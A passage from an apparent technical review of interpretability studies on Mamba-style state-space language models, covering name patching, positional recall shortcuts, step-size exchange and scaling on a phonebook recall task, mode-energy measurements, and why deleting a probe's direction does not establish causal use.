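They then edited the stored names. For each name in each of the five places where a name can appear, they averaged the input to the state-space part at the following token over 50 to 100 prompts. Then they subtracted the old name's average and added the new one's. In more than 95% of cases, the new name ended up with a higher logit than the old one, which is easier to achieve than making the new name the model's top prediction. Still, the edit changed only the input at the token after the name, so the state doesn't seem to depend on anything from the name's own position. Adding and subtracting averages also works better than overwriting the input with an average, which suggests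 that the layer stores names roughly linearly.

Averages from the first three places were interchangeable, but averages from the fourth and fifth were much less compatible with them. Names in the last two places are second mentions, which the model has to detect to find the missing friend. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso argue that an earlier layer must have marked the second mentions, because the filter in this model effectively reaches only two tokens back and so can't distinguish the third name from the fifth. But at the token after the name, the filter's input also includes that token, which is "went" after the third name and "gave" after the fifth. That difference might be enough to mark the second sentence.

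Finally, they replaced layer 39's state after a chosen token with the state from a prompt with a different name. This changed the answer when the chosen token was anywhere from one token after the altered name to the last token. The test resembles the state exchange described earlier, but replaces the state after the token instead of before it. The result also addresses the earlier concern about chains of convolutions in short prompts, since it shows that the state carries the name in layer 39, at least.

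When they replaced the layer's output instead, only the final position mattered. They also had a smaller version of the model that kept only the most important connections between layers and was 85.2% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 83.8% when they cut all of layer 39's outgoing connections except those at the last token. Layer 39 is therefore a state readout at the final "to" in these sentence templates. We still don't know how the model picks one of the three stored names, or most of what happens before layer 39.

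### Training without a convolution on other tasks

Recurrent models have to do more than recall values by key. *Refit the Probe* compares four-layer Mambas trained with the usual four-token convolution to ones trained with a one-token convolution, on three tasks that involve no key-value pairs. In permutation composition, each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model has to keep track of their order. In parity, the model has to determine whether a count is odd or even. In the third task, it has to determine how deeply the current bracket is nested.

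| Task | Change in accuracy without the convolution (points) | Models trained with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation composition | −12.64 | 4 / 4 |
| Parity | −6.83 | 4 / 4 |
| Bracket depth | +4.04 (not significant) | 8 / 4 |

The baselines match the paper's accuracies on sequences of 120 tokens, three times the training length. So the figures appear to measure performance on sequences longer than those in training, and the effect at the training length could be different.

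*Refit the Probe* treats these results as a qualification of Arora and colleagues' conclusion, which it considers strongest for computations that depend on local order. Permutation composition is one such computation, since a swap followed by a rotation gives a different result from a rotation followed by a swap. Parity does not depend on token order, yet the model without a convolution does worse on it.

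The two sets of results don't really conflict. Without keys and values, a convolution has nothing to bind, so whatever it contributes to parity must be something else. A model trained without a convolution may also learn a substitute, as Mamba did on the tree task. The bracket result therefore shows that Mamba can learn nesting depth about equally well without a convolution, but not that the convolution does nothing in a model that has one. Showing that would take a patch on the intact model, like Arora and colleagues' or the one on layer 39.

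### Recall by position

The explanation so far has been that Mamba finds a value by matching its key. You, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, found that it also relies on where the key-value pairs usually appear. They trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba on a recall task padded with random tokens, placing the pairs at the beginning, at the end or anywhere in the text. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

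| Pairs in training | Tested at the beginning | Tested at the end | Tested anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 99.7 | 15.4 | 22.4 |
| At the end | 82.6 | 99.4 | 54.1 |
| Anywhere | 90.8 | 78.1 | 81.0 |

A model that had learned only to match keys should do about equally well wherever the pairs appear, but the results in the first row vary greatly with position. Pythia, a Transformer of similar size, was trained with the pairs at the beginning and still scored about 94% when You and colleagues moved them. In another test, they made all the keys in a prompt identical, so the model couldn't choose a value by matching keys. The Mamba trained on early pairs mostly returned values from the first quarter of the list, and the one trained on late pairs mostly returned values from the last quarter.

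You et al. describe a second shortcut, a reliance on short, familiar token patterns, but the evidence for it is weaker. A model trained on one-token values scored zero when values had two tokens, but its training had never required it to continue a value past the first token. They also tested two-token keys that all ended in the same token. Accuracy stayed above 90% with four pairs and fell sharply with more. A model that used only the last token of the key would score about 25% with four pairs, so Mamba must have used the first token as well. Both tokens of the key are within the convolution's window when the value begins.

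They attribute both shortcuts to the short convolution. It feeds into the step size, so in their view what the layer stores depends on a few neighbouring tokens. They added a long convolution, which lets distant tokens influence the step size as well, but they didn't test their explanation by patching or removing the short one.

For a model trained on early pairs, the addition raised accuracy on late pairs from 15.4% to 42.0%. But doubling the size of the state alone raised it to 40.2%, so this gain is weak evidence about the convolution. On a harder task, with four-token keys and eight-token values scattered through the text, the model with the addition reached 80.5% accuracy, while the original model and the models with larger states all stayed below 5%. A four-token window can't hold a whole four-token key and the start of its value, so the convolution's short reach may well be part of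 the problem here.

This also affects how far the patching results generalize. In Arora and colleagues' recall task, a key, its value and the next key are always the same distances apart, so binding a pair at the next key could itself be a local pattern that the model learned from this layout. Repeating the patches on the convolution's output with a varying number of filler tokens between the pairs would show whether the binding still happens at a fixed distance.

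### Gathering and aggregating in large models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for the two jobs in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam answered by letter, so the model has to both know the answer and find its letter in the prompt. They propose that a gather head condenses each option into its last token, usually the line break, and that an aggregate head in a later layer fetches the right summary at the end of the prompt. Gathering corresponds to binding a key to its value, and aggregating corresponds to fetching that value.

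To find these heads, they removed layers from the end of each model until its MMLU score collapsed, and kept the smallest version that still worked. In the last two layers of that version, they zeroed all but a few heads. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B (a Transformer), Llamba-8B (a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate it), and Falcon-Mamba-7B (a Mamba-1 model). In Falcon-Mamba, they kept four of the 8,192 channels per layer. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 25%.

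| Kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate heads | 66.3 | 58.9 | 52.3 |
| Aggregate heads only | 24.4 | 42.2 | 35.9 |
| Gather heads only | 25.6 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| Neither | 25.6 | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed, so the heads seem specific to finding the letter. In Llama, neither kind of head is useful without the other. Bick and colleagues also describe the recurrent models as falling to near-random levels, but with one kind of head left, these models still score 11 to 17 points above chance, so they must find the letter partly by other means.

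This is even clearer in the full models, where disabling 30 retrieval heads lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.7%, but Llamba's only from 60.7% to 58.1%. The few heads that the pruned Llamba depends on are largely replaceable in the full model.

Fetching appears to be the harder task for a recurrent state. Bick and colleagues built another version of Llamba by training each layer separately to copy the matching layer of Llama, and it scored 33% on MMLU. They then restored the original attention layers one at a time. Most of these swaps barely changed the score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17, which contains two strong aggregate heads, raised it to 50%. Restoring just one of those heads gave 44%.

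Bick and colleagues contrast their account with Arora and colleagues' finding of direct retrieval, and attribute the difference to shallow models and synthetic tasks. Arora and colleagues suggest that the tree task links the two accounts. In ordinary text, the items to be bound are at varying distances from each other, so a pretrained Mamba may use the two-layer solution even though it has a convolution.

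The length of the options makes this plausible. In one of Bick and colleagues' examples, the option "A. WPA" is split into the tokens "A", ".", "W", "PA" and a line break. At the line break, the letter is four tokens back, one more than a single convolution can reach. But convolutions in earlier layers could have brought the letter closer, and zeroing a head removes both what it received through the convolution and what it read from its state.

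Bick and colleagues also restricted each gather head to tokens within one option and each aggregate head to the last tokens of the options, and reported that accuracy held up. This restriction applies to the recurrence, so the convolution could still carry information across the border between two options. To separate the two routes, one could corrupt an option's letter in Falcon-Mamba and restore only the gather layer's convolution output at the line break. If this recovered the right answer, the letter would have reached the line break before the gather layer's recurrence. If the answer recovered only after restoring the state from just before the line break, the recurrent state would have carried the letter there.

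## Testing whether the step size decides what is stored

The patches described so far track information that a model has kept. A fixed-size state can't keep everything, so some tokens must leave a stronger trace than others. The usual explanation is the step size, because a large step size writes the current token strongly and fades what the state held before. Gu and Dao compared models in which different combinations of the step size, the write map and the read map depended on the input, and found that making the step size depend on the input mattered most.

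Some tasks don't need it, though. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* describes a minimal circuit for recalling values by key that has no step size and no fading:

h_t = h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

The circuit adds every token to the state at full strength and uses the read and write maps to retrieve the right value. It works with high probability if the state is large enough. The required size grows linearly with the number of facts and logarithmically with the vocabulary size. A model that stores everything does not select what to store, so testing whether the step size controls that selection requires a task in which the information needed later can be identified beforehand.

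### A phonebook with the question first

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, gave models with 8 billion parameters a list of names and phone numbers, then asked for one person's number. A Transformer answered almost perfectly on lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 began to fail at around 500 tokens, often giving a number with several of the right digits in the right places. Naming the person before the list helped, but both Mamba models still lost accuracy well within their training length.

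Lack of room is a poor explanation for this second failure, because ten random digits amount to about 33 bits, while the state of a single layer in the Mamba-2 model consists of 1,048,576 numbers. Yarden and colleagues therefore used the question-first version to look for another cause. Their prompts first name the target person twice and ask the model to memorise that person's number. They then list entries such as "John Doe: 3948874628" and finally ask for the number.

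They also made a marked version of each prompt, adding only the word "target" before the right entry. Without the marker, only the name distinguishes this entry from the rest, and the name matters only because of a request that may be thousands of tokens back. A layer computes its step size from its current input, so the step size can't respond to the request until earlier layers have added the match to the residual stream. With the marker, the words next to the number are enough to show that it is important.

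The two Mamba-2 models are the 8-billion-parameter model from Waleffe and colleagues, which has 56 layers, and Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model with 64 layers that Mistral AI tuned to follow instructions and write code. Both have a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 128 heads per layer, so each layer computes 128 step sizes per token. Most experiments used 150 entries for the 8-billion model and 400 for Codestral Mamba, which is better at the task.

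Each entry contains ten digits, a name and punctuation, so it takes at least about 14 tokens, and a list of 150 entries is more than 2,000 tokens long. In a 56-layer model, a chain of four-token convolutions spans only 169 tokens. For most positions in the list, the requested name can therefore reach the right entry only through the recurrent state of some layer.

### Accuracy and the contents of the state

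Yarden and colleagues tested 500 prompts at each list length, counting an answer as correct only if all ten digits matched. Accuracy on unmarked prompts fell steadily as the list grew. The marker made this decline much slower and more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists. Codestral Mamba showed the same pattern.

The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the marker makes the model store the number more strongly or makes the number easier to retrieve at the end, which could happen if the model looks up whatever followed "target".

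To separate storage from retrieval, Yarden and colleagues used the profession probe described earlier, which reads the flattened state before the model has to answer. They generated 15,000 prompts and held out a fifth for testing. They recorded each layer's state right after the target's profession and again after later professions, up to 64 times per training prompt. Guessing among the 20 professions would be right 5% of the time. The probe was more accurate on marked prompts, and its accuracy rose at considerably earlier layers.

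The two versions of the prompt therefore produce different states well before the final request. Yarden and colleagues conclude that the model fails to store the number properly, rather than failing to extract it at the end. The probe alone can't establish this, because the state also contains traces of other people's professions. A linear probe applies the same weights to every prompt, so it can't look up whichever name the prompt asked for, as the model's read map can. If the state held every profession equally well, each stored under its owner's name, the probe would score poorly even though the model could still answer. The marker might then improve the probe's score just by causing the target to be stored under a word that is the same in every prompt.

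Each probe has over a million inputs, only 12,000 training prompts and no weight penalty, so it could overfit. This is less of a concern here than in a comparison of different activations, because the same conditions apply to marked and unmarked prompts. Overfitting could lower both scores without creating the difference between them.

### When relevance reaches the step sizes

If the marker changes what the model stores, the step sizes at the target's digits should differ from those at other digits. Yarden and colleagues averaged the step sizes over all heads in each layer. They used the values before the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), because averaging after a nonlinear function distorts the comparison. On marked prompts, the difference between target and other digits appeared earlier and was larger. However, the average can miss changes in individual heads, since it stays the same if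 half of them raise their step size at the target and the other half lower it by the same amount.

A probe can detect such opposing changes because it weights each head separately. Yarden and colleagues trained probes to tell the target entry from the others, using activations at the last digit of each number. One set of probes received a layer's 4,096 input values, and another received the layer's 128 step sizes. The score was the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random target entry above a random other entry, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

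Probes could decode the target from the input after one or two layers on marked prompts, but on unmarked prompts decodability took nearly ten layers to level off. In both cases, the target first became decodable from the step sizes at about the same layer as from the input, but it took roughly ten more layers to become fully decodable from them.

The probes show that the model works out which entry is relevant even without the marker, but this information appears late in the input and even later in the step sizes.

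Mamba-2 computes its step sizes from 128 weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in the layer's normalised input. Any 128 such sums would probably lose some information, so some of the second delay is to be expected. To see whether the delay is specific to step sizes, a researcher could fit the same probe to 128 random weighted sums of the input. If the target could be decoded from the random sums several layers earlier than from the step sizes, the delay would have to come from how the model computes its step sizes. If the random sums showed the same delay, the probe's smaller number of inputs would be enough to explain it.

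The probe could also succeed because some heads lower their step size at the target, which would make those heads store the number less strongly. Its success therefore doesn't show that the step sizes are useful, and only changing them can reveal whether they help or hurt.

### Exchanging step sizes at ten tokens

Yarden and colleagues ran the marked and unmarked versions of each prompt and saved the step sizes at the ten digits of the target's number. They then reran the unmarked prompt with the marked prompt's step sizes in every layer and head, and accuracy rose almost to the level of marked prompts. When they reran the marked prompt with the unmarked prompt's step sizes, accuracy fell to the unmarked level.

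Exchanging the step sizes in both directions rules out several alternatives. If the marker mainly helped the model find the number at the end, new step sizes at the digits wouldn't have rescued the unmarked prompts. If the marker had worked through several routes, each sufficient alone, removing its effect on the step sizes wouldn't have removed the benefit. Performance on the marked prompts also fell only to about the level of the unmarked prompts, so the exchange doesn't seem to have caused general damage.

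A number can vanish from the state because the model wrote it weakly or because later entries overwrote it. The exchange let the model compute the step sizes at all later entries as usual, yet it recovered nearly all of the marker's benefit, so better protection from later entries can't explain much of the difference between the two versions.

Intervening on ten tokens replaces 71,680 step sizes, because the model has 128 heads in each of 56 layers. A new step size in an early layer also changes that layer's output at the same token, which changes the input, write map and read map in every later layer. The measured effect includes all these changes as well as the change in what is stored.

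Step sizes don't have this much influence everywhere. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) altered them in Mamba-2 heads that respond to boundary tokens, and the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats.

### Scaling them up and down

The exchange shows that the marked prompt's step sizes work better, but marked prompts also fail on some long lists. To test whether the model could do better still, Yarden and colleagues multiplied the unmarked prompt's own step sizes at the target's ten digits by a constant. Large factors brought accuracy close to 100%, and factors below 1 brought it close to zero.

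For example, in a head with A = −1 and a step size of 0.01 at each of a number's ten digits, each digit enters the state with weight 0.01, and 90% of the earlier content remains after the last digit. Making the step sizes ten times as large raises each digit's weight to 0.1 and leaves only 37% of the earlier content. Both changes strengthen the number relative to what came before it. The digits don't benefit equally, because each one also fades the digits before it. At the end of the number, the last digit is ten times as strong in the state as it would be without scaling, and the first digit is 4.4 times as strong. With a factor of 100, this head would almost erase the first digit, and the model would have to rely on heads that fade more slowly.

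The scaling experiment is the strongest evidence that the state has room for the number, because the same model, with the same state size and the same list, can store and report it when the step sizes are increased. A uniform increase across the 128 heads is enough, so the exact pattern of step sizes isn't critical.

The researchers have to know where the right answer is before they can scale the step size there, so the experiment does the selecting for the model. If one number is stored far more strongly than the others, the model might repeat it whichever person the prompt asks about. Scaling the step size at the digits of a different entry would test this. If the model then gave the wrong person's number, the near-perfect accuracy would show that it can store and read out a strongly written number, but not that it can still match a number to a name.

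### Which layers come too early

To find out where in the network the step sizes matter, Yarden and colleagues repeated the exchange on unmarked prompts, first in layer 1, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on until it covered every layer. Accuracy rose gradually over a continuous range of early and middle layers, and deeper layers added little. In the earlier part of that range, the probes could already identify the target from a layer's input, but the layer's step sizes did not yet reflect it well.

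The study's main finding is that the model represents which entry is relevant before its step sizes respond. By the time they do, the computation has passed some of the layers where a larger step size would have helped.

The curve of accuracy against depth is cumulative, so it gives limited evidence about any single layer. Accuracy can't rise much above the level of marked prompts, so once patching the early layers has brought it there, patching later ones can't raise it much further. Patches in early layers also improve the input to later layers, which may then compute better step sizes without being patched. Adding layers from the last one backwards, or patching a few neighbouring layers at a time, would show whether the deeper layers are unimportant.

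Another reason to expect the gains in early layers is that exchanging step sizes can only have an effect where they differ between the two versions of the prompt. In deep layers the unmarked step sizes have caught up with the marked ones, so replacing them changes little, even if those layers are important for storing the number. The experiment therefore locates the layers where the delay reduces accuracy, which may be only some of the layers that store the number. Scaling the step sizes one group of layers at a time would avoid this problem, because scaling changes them even where the two versions match.

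Yarden and colleagues also exchanged the layer's whole input at the ten digits, which changes the write and read maps as well as the step size. The accuracy curve looked much the same. They take this as a sign that the main problem in these layers is poorly set step sizes rather than the other input-dependent parts. That is plausible, but exchanging the step sizes alone already recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, so a larger exchange that includes them has little room to do better. Exchanging only the write maps while keeping the unmarked step sizes would directly test how much the write maps contribute.

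These results all come from one artificial task in two Mamba-2 models. Each phonebook entry is either relevant or irrelevant, whereas in ordinary text many earlier passages are somewhat relevant to what follows. Waleffe and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on the task would improve accuracy, and Yarden and colleagues likewise raise the possibility that the delay comes from training that rewards using nearby text. They couldn't test Mamba-3 because the available models are too small for the task.

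The other cause they consider is the design itself, in which a token's step size depends on that token's representation alone. This resembles the diagnosis by You and colleagues, who added a long convolution so that distant tokens could influence the step size. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, compute the step size from the recurrent state:

Δ_t = σ(w ⊙ h_{t−1})

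Here σ maps each value to between 0 and 1, w is a learned vector, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so each number in the state gets its own step size. Within a single layer, the same token can have a large step size in one context and a small one in another. Zattra and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on a task that requires finding an earlier token and repeating what followed it, with about a hundredth of the parameters and training sequences that Mamba's recurrence needed. Their model also keeps the write and read maps fixed and simplifies the update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new step size. They tested it on small tasks, not on language models of the size used for the phonebook.

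### Measuring which parts of the state carry the output

The phonebook study seems to conflict with *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026). In that paper, freezing the step size has almost no effect, and the write map accounts for most of what changes from one text to another.

Bhattacharya studies the individual numbers in a channel's state, of which Mamba-1 has 16, and calls them modes. Modes never mix with one another in the update, so the channel's output is the sum of what each mode contributes, plus the direct path around the state. The contribution of mode i at token t is

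m_{t,i} = g_t C_{t,i} h_{t,i}

where g_t is the value of the output gate. If a researcher drops some modes, the squared error over a stretch of text is

error = sum of G_{ij} over all pairs i, j of dropped modes, with G_{ij} = Σ_t m_{t,i} m_{t,j}

The pairs include each mode with itself, which gives the mode's own energy G_{ii}. The other pairs are needed because contributions can cancel. If one mode contributes 3 at every token and another contributes −3, dropping either one alone causes a squared error of 9 per token, but dropping both causes none. After a single run, the table G gives the exact error for each of the 65,536 ways to choose among 16 modes. Bhattacharya compared these predictions with the errors from actually removing modes in 4,464 cases, and they typically agreed to about one part in a million. In Mamba-2, the extra normalisation after the recurrence mixes the modes, so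 the formula holds only for the output before that step.

Bhattacharya then tested whether the same modes matter in every text, using 96 stretches of 1,024 tokens from prose, code and technical writing. Half of the modes in each channel were kept. A fixed selection kept the modes with the most energy on average in other stretches, while a flexible one kept those with the most energy in the stretch being tested. The migration gap is the flexible selection's error divided by the fixed selection's error, so a value near 1 means the same modes matter everywhere. In the most affected layer of each model, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.57, which means the fixed selection's error was about twice the flexible selection's.

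The flexible selection has an unfair advantage because its error is measured on the same text used to make the selection. The effect looks more modest when we directly compare how much the sets of important modes differ between texts. The sets differed more between kinds of text than within one kind in all 368 layers of the eight models, but the median ratio was only 1.15 to 1.32, and an early pilot had missed the threshold of 1.5 that Bhattacharya set in advance.

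### Freezing one signal at a time

To find what causes the migration, Bhattacharya recomputed each layer's modes with one input-dependent signal frozen at its average over the texts. If that signal causes it, the gap should move towards 1. The table gives the median gap over the layers with the most migration for Mamba-1 and over all layers for Mamba-2.

| Signal frozen | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
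|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read map C | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size Δ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Freezing the write map removes nearly all of the migration, while freezing the step size barely changes it. These results also show that the flexible selection's built-in advantage is small, because otherwise the gap would stay well below 1 with B frozen. Freezing a signal can also change the overall strength of a layer's output, so Bhattacharya repeated the write-map test with the total energy restored. The gap only changed from 0.964 to 0.968.

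Bhattacharya calls the write map both necessary and largely sufficient for the migration, but the evidence for "largely sufficient" is weaker. When the write map varied and the other two signals were frozen, the gap in Mamba-1 was 0.87, about a third of the way from 0.96 back to 0.70. Most of the migration therefore needs the write map to vary together with at least one other signal.

The small effect of the step size follows largely from the equations. All modes in a channel share one step size, so increasing it strengthens the write to every mode by the same factor. In Mamba-1, the step size can still change the balance between modes because they fade at different rates. In Mamba-2, all modes in a head fade at the same rate, so the step size can change the balance only indirectly, by giving some tokens more weight than others that write to different modes.

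### How strongly to write, and where

The phonebook result and the frozen signals are compatible, as a two-mode example shows. Suppose a digit arrives with input 1 and write map (0.6, 0.8). A step size of 0.1 adds (0.06, 0.08) to the state, and a step size of 1 adds (0.6, 0.8), which is ten times as much in the same proportions. Changing the write map to (0.8, −0.6) instead changes the direction of what the digit adds but not the amount. The phonebook exchange changes how strongly the model writes ten particular tokens. Bhattacharya's gap measures how the output is distributed over the modes, which doesn't change when every mode is multiplied by the same factor.

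The two studies also measure different outcomes. Bhattacharya adds up a layer's output over 1,024 tokens of ordinary text, where ten strongly written digits could easily go unnoticed. The frozen-signal test measures only that layer's output, so it doesn't show whether the model would still give the right answer with a frozen step size. The phonebook exchange measures the answer, but it can't show which modes hold the number.

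Bhattacharya removed half of the modes from the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1. Perplexity rose from 12.4 to 14.2 when the modes were chosen by their energy, and to 52.5 when they were chosen by step-size activity. The step size is therefore a poor guide to which modes to remove when shrinking the state, even if it strongly affects which tokens the model remembers.

Kousar and Zia tested how freezing a signal affects the model's behaviour. They gave the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model sequences of 256 random tokens, each sequence followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict the copy only if it remembers the first half. The intact model's loss was 5.81 nats lower on the copy than on the first half. Kousar and Zia then froze one signal in all 24 layers, either at a single average or at a separate average for each position in the sequence. The table shows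 how many nats lower the loss on the copy still was.

| Signal frozen | Single average | Average for each position |
|---|---|---|
| Write map B | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Read map C | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Step size Δ | 0.50 | 2.70 |

Freezing the step size at a single average is nearly as destructive as freezing either map, so the model depends on the step size for copying. Freezing it at a separate average for each position lets it vary with position but not with the token. This keeps almost half of the benefit, although the share of tokens the model copies correctly drops from 19% to 2.5%. Freezing either map removes nearly all of the benefit with both kinds of average, because the model needs the maps to tell tokens apart.

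Every sequence in this test has the same layout, so a fixed schedule of step sizes can help somewhat. In the phonebook, the right step sizes depend on whose number the prompt asked for, so a schedule based on position alone could not provide them.

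## Why deleting a probe's direction does not show whether the model needs it

Freezing a step size or a write map disturbs everything that passes through it, so researchers need a narrower intervention to test a single property, such as whether a count is odd or even. They can try using a linear probe to find a direction along which the property varies, then deleting that direction, but this may not delete the property itself.

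### One direction and two copies

Let h be an activation, such as the residual stream after some layer, and let w be the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. The product h·w is the amount of h that lies along w, and the ablation subtracts it:

h′ = h − (h·w) w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). The model continues from h′. The original probe now gives every prompt the same score, so its accuracy drops to chance. Researchers usually infer that the model needed the property if the model's task accuracy also drops, and that it didn't if task accuracy stays the same. *Refit the Probe* points out that both inferences assume the deletion removed the property from the layer.

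The paper's counterexample is an activation that holds a property y twice, h = (y, y). For example, y could be 1 for an odd count and −1 for an even one. If the probe uses only the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a newly fitted probe can still read y from the second coordinate without error. The effect on the task depends on which coordinates the model uses.

| The model reads | Value before | Value after | Effect on the answer |
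|---|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | y | 0 | The model has to guess |
| The second coordinate | y | y | None |
| The sum of both | 2y | y | None, because the sign is the same |

The model needs y in all three cases, but accuracy falls in only one.

The example depends on the probe using one copy and ignoring the other. A probe with a weight penalty would give two identical copies equal weight, and deleting its direction would remove both. But in a real network, the copies are mixed with other information. The probe learns whichever combination separates the labels best, and later layers may use a different combination.

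### Fitting a second probe

The researcher can easily check this assumption by fitting a new probe to h′ after the deletion. If the property is gone, the new probe should do no better than chance.

*Refit the Probe* applies this check to parity, permutation composition and bracket depth, the three tasks introduced earlier. The models had to give the current answer at every position, so the property the probes decoded was also the answer to the task. The experiments used small versions of five architectures (a Transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU). Each model had four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers, and trained on 50,000 sequences of 40 tokens, with four random seeds per combination of task and architecture. The experiments also included fine-tuned versions of the 130-million-parameter Mamba and two Pythia Transformers.

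In the last layer of the small Mamba trained on parity, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987, and the probe fitted after the deletion scored 0.988. In the first layer of the Transformer trained on brackets, both probes scored 1.000. A probe for 11 possible depths has ten independent directions instead of one, but a refitted probe recovered its accuracy even after the researcher deleted all ten. Across the 60 small models, 58 of the refitted probes came within 0.02 of their original accuracy after one deletion. The two exceptions were both for Mambas trained on parity, and only one lost much accuracy.

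Deleting the probe's direction still lowered the small models' accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, although the refitted probes could read the depth as well as before. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain this drop, because deleting random directions with about the same variance lowered accuracy by at most 0.4% in all 32 combinations of model and task tested.

A large drop in performance after deleting the direction shows that later computation is sensitive to that direction and can't switch to the other copies of the depth, but not what would happen if the model had no access to the depth. The direction could also carry other information that the model needs.

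### Deleting until no probe succeeds

A stronger test removes every direction that a linear probe can use. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a procedure for this in 2020, called iterative nullspace projection. Each round trains a new probe and keeps only the part of the activation that lies in the probe's nullspace, which is the set of changes that leave the probe's score the same.

1. Fit a linear probe to a layer's activations and delete its direction from all of them.
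2. Fit a new probe to what remains and delete its direction too.
3. Repeat until the latest probe does no better than chance or the procedure reaches a fixed limit. *Refit the Probe* allows 100 directions in the small models and 256 in the pretrained ones.
4. Run the model again, deleting all k collected directions at that layer, and measure its accuracy on the task.
5. Repeat step 4 with k random directions as a size-matched control.

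In 2021, Elazar and colleagues combined this kind of erasure with a measurement of the model's behaviour, a method they called amnesic probing. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), their main finding was that a probe's success at decoding a property need not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

Tasks with different numbers of answers have different chance levels, so *Refit the Probe* reports relative drops:

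relative drop = (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

If a model scores 99% on parity, where chance is 50%, a relative drop of 89% takes it to about 55%.

Deleting just the probe's direction lowered the small models' performance on parity and permutations by between 0 and 4.9%. Erasing the whole subspace lowered it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten pairings of these two tasks with the five architectures. The table gives the average relative drop at the layer where the property first becomes fully readable, with the drop from erasing a random subspace of the same size in brackets.

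| Architecture | Parity | Permutations | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% (0.1%) | 96.8% (3.9%) | 93.2% (58.6%) |
| Mamba | 46.4% (0.0%) | 97.4% (1.0%) | 69.9% (30.7%) |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2% (0.0%) | 98.1% (2.1%) | 85.0% (35.4%) |

*Refit the Probe* concludes that the model relies on the readable representations for most of the task. This is not very surprising for parity and permutations. The answer first becomes fully readable in the last of the four layers, so little more than a final normalisation and the output layer comes after the erasure. The output layer is a linear decoder of the answer, so we would expect it to fail if no linear probe can find the answer. The earlier drops were near zero because the output layer was reading the answer along a different direction from the probe's.

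The bracket task is a better test of this conclusion because depth becomes readable in the first layer of the Transformer and in the second or third layer of the Mamba models, which leaves some computation to disrupt. But the procedure had to delete most of the 128 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions is also very damaging, so only about 35 to 50 percentage points of the drop are specific to depth.

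Random directions don't control for everything, either. Tiwari and colleagues note that an intervention of this kind should be complete, removing all of the target property, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so erasing it is likely to damage both counts too. Erasing a random subspace of the same size would not damage them in the same way.

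### Incomplete and nonlinear erasure

The contrast is greatest in the pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters. On parity, deleting the probe's direction in its last layer reduced performance by 0.02%, while subspace erasure reduced it by 89%, compared with 1.3% for random subspaces of the same size. Only 4 of 16 erasure runs reached chance before hitting the limit. A large drop after an incomplete erasure still shows that the deleted directions mattered, but a small drop would be ambiguous because the model could be using whatever the erasure left behind.

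Complete linear erasure can also give ambiguous results. The small Mamba on parity is the exception among the ten combinations, with an average drop of 46% that varied widely between seeds. In one seed, erasure reduced the linear probe to chance without hurting the model's performance. The answer must still have been available to the model in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

This could happen even in the last layer. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) or (1, −1) for odd counts and (1, 3) or (1, −3) for even ones, with all four equally common. The average is (1, 0) for both odd and even counts, so logistic regression, the usual method for fitting a linear probe, assigns zero weights and does no better than chance. But the final normalisation divides each vector by its length, or by something proportional to it. Dividing by length makes the first coordinate 0.71 for odd counts and 0.32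 for even ones, so a linear output layer can distinguish them.

*Refit the Probe* found that a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers where the small models' answers are most readable. This doesn't rule out a second, nonlinear copy of the answer, because the linear probes already scored above 99%, which left almost no room for improvement. Fitting the nonlinear probe after the erasure would be a better test.

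### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

In the pretrained models, intervening on bracket depth worked poorly at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The table shows the relative drop from deleting the probe's direction, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Most readable layer | Drop there | Most fragile layer | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |
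| Pythia, 160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia, 410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |

The largest drops vary by about 20 points between seeds, so their exact sizes aren't reliable, but each is at least 41 times the drop from deleting a random direction. In Mamba, the effect of the deletion shrinks almost to nothing from layer 19 to layer 23, while the probe's accuracy rises to 99.0%. A researcher who tested only layer 23 would conclude that Mamba hardly uses the depth it has computed.

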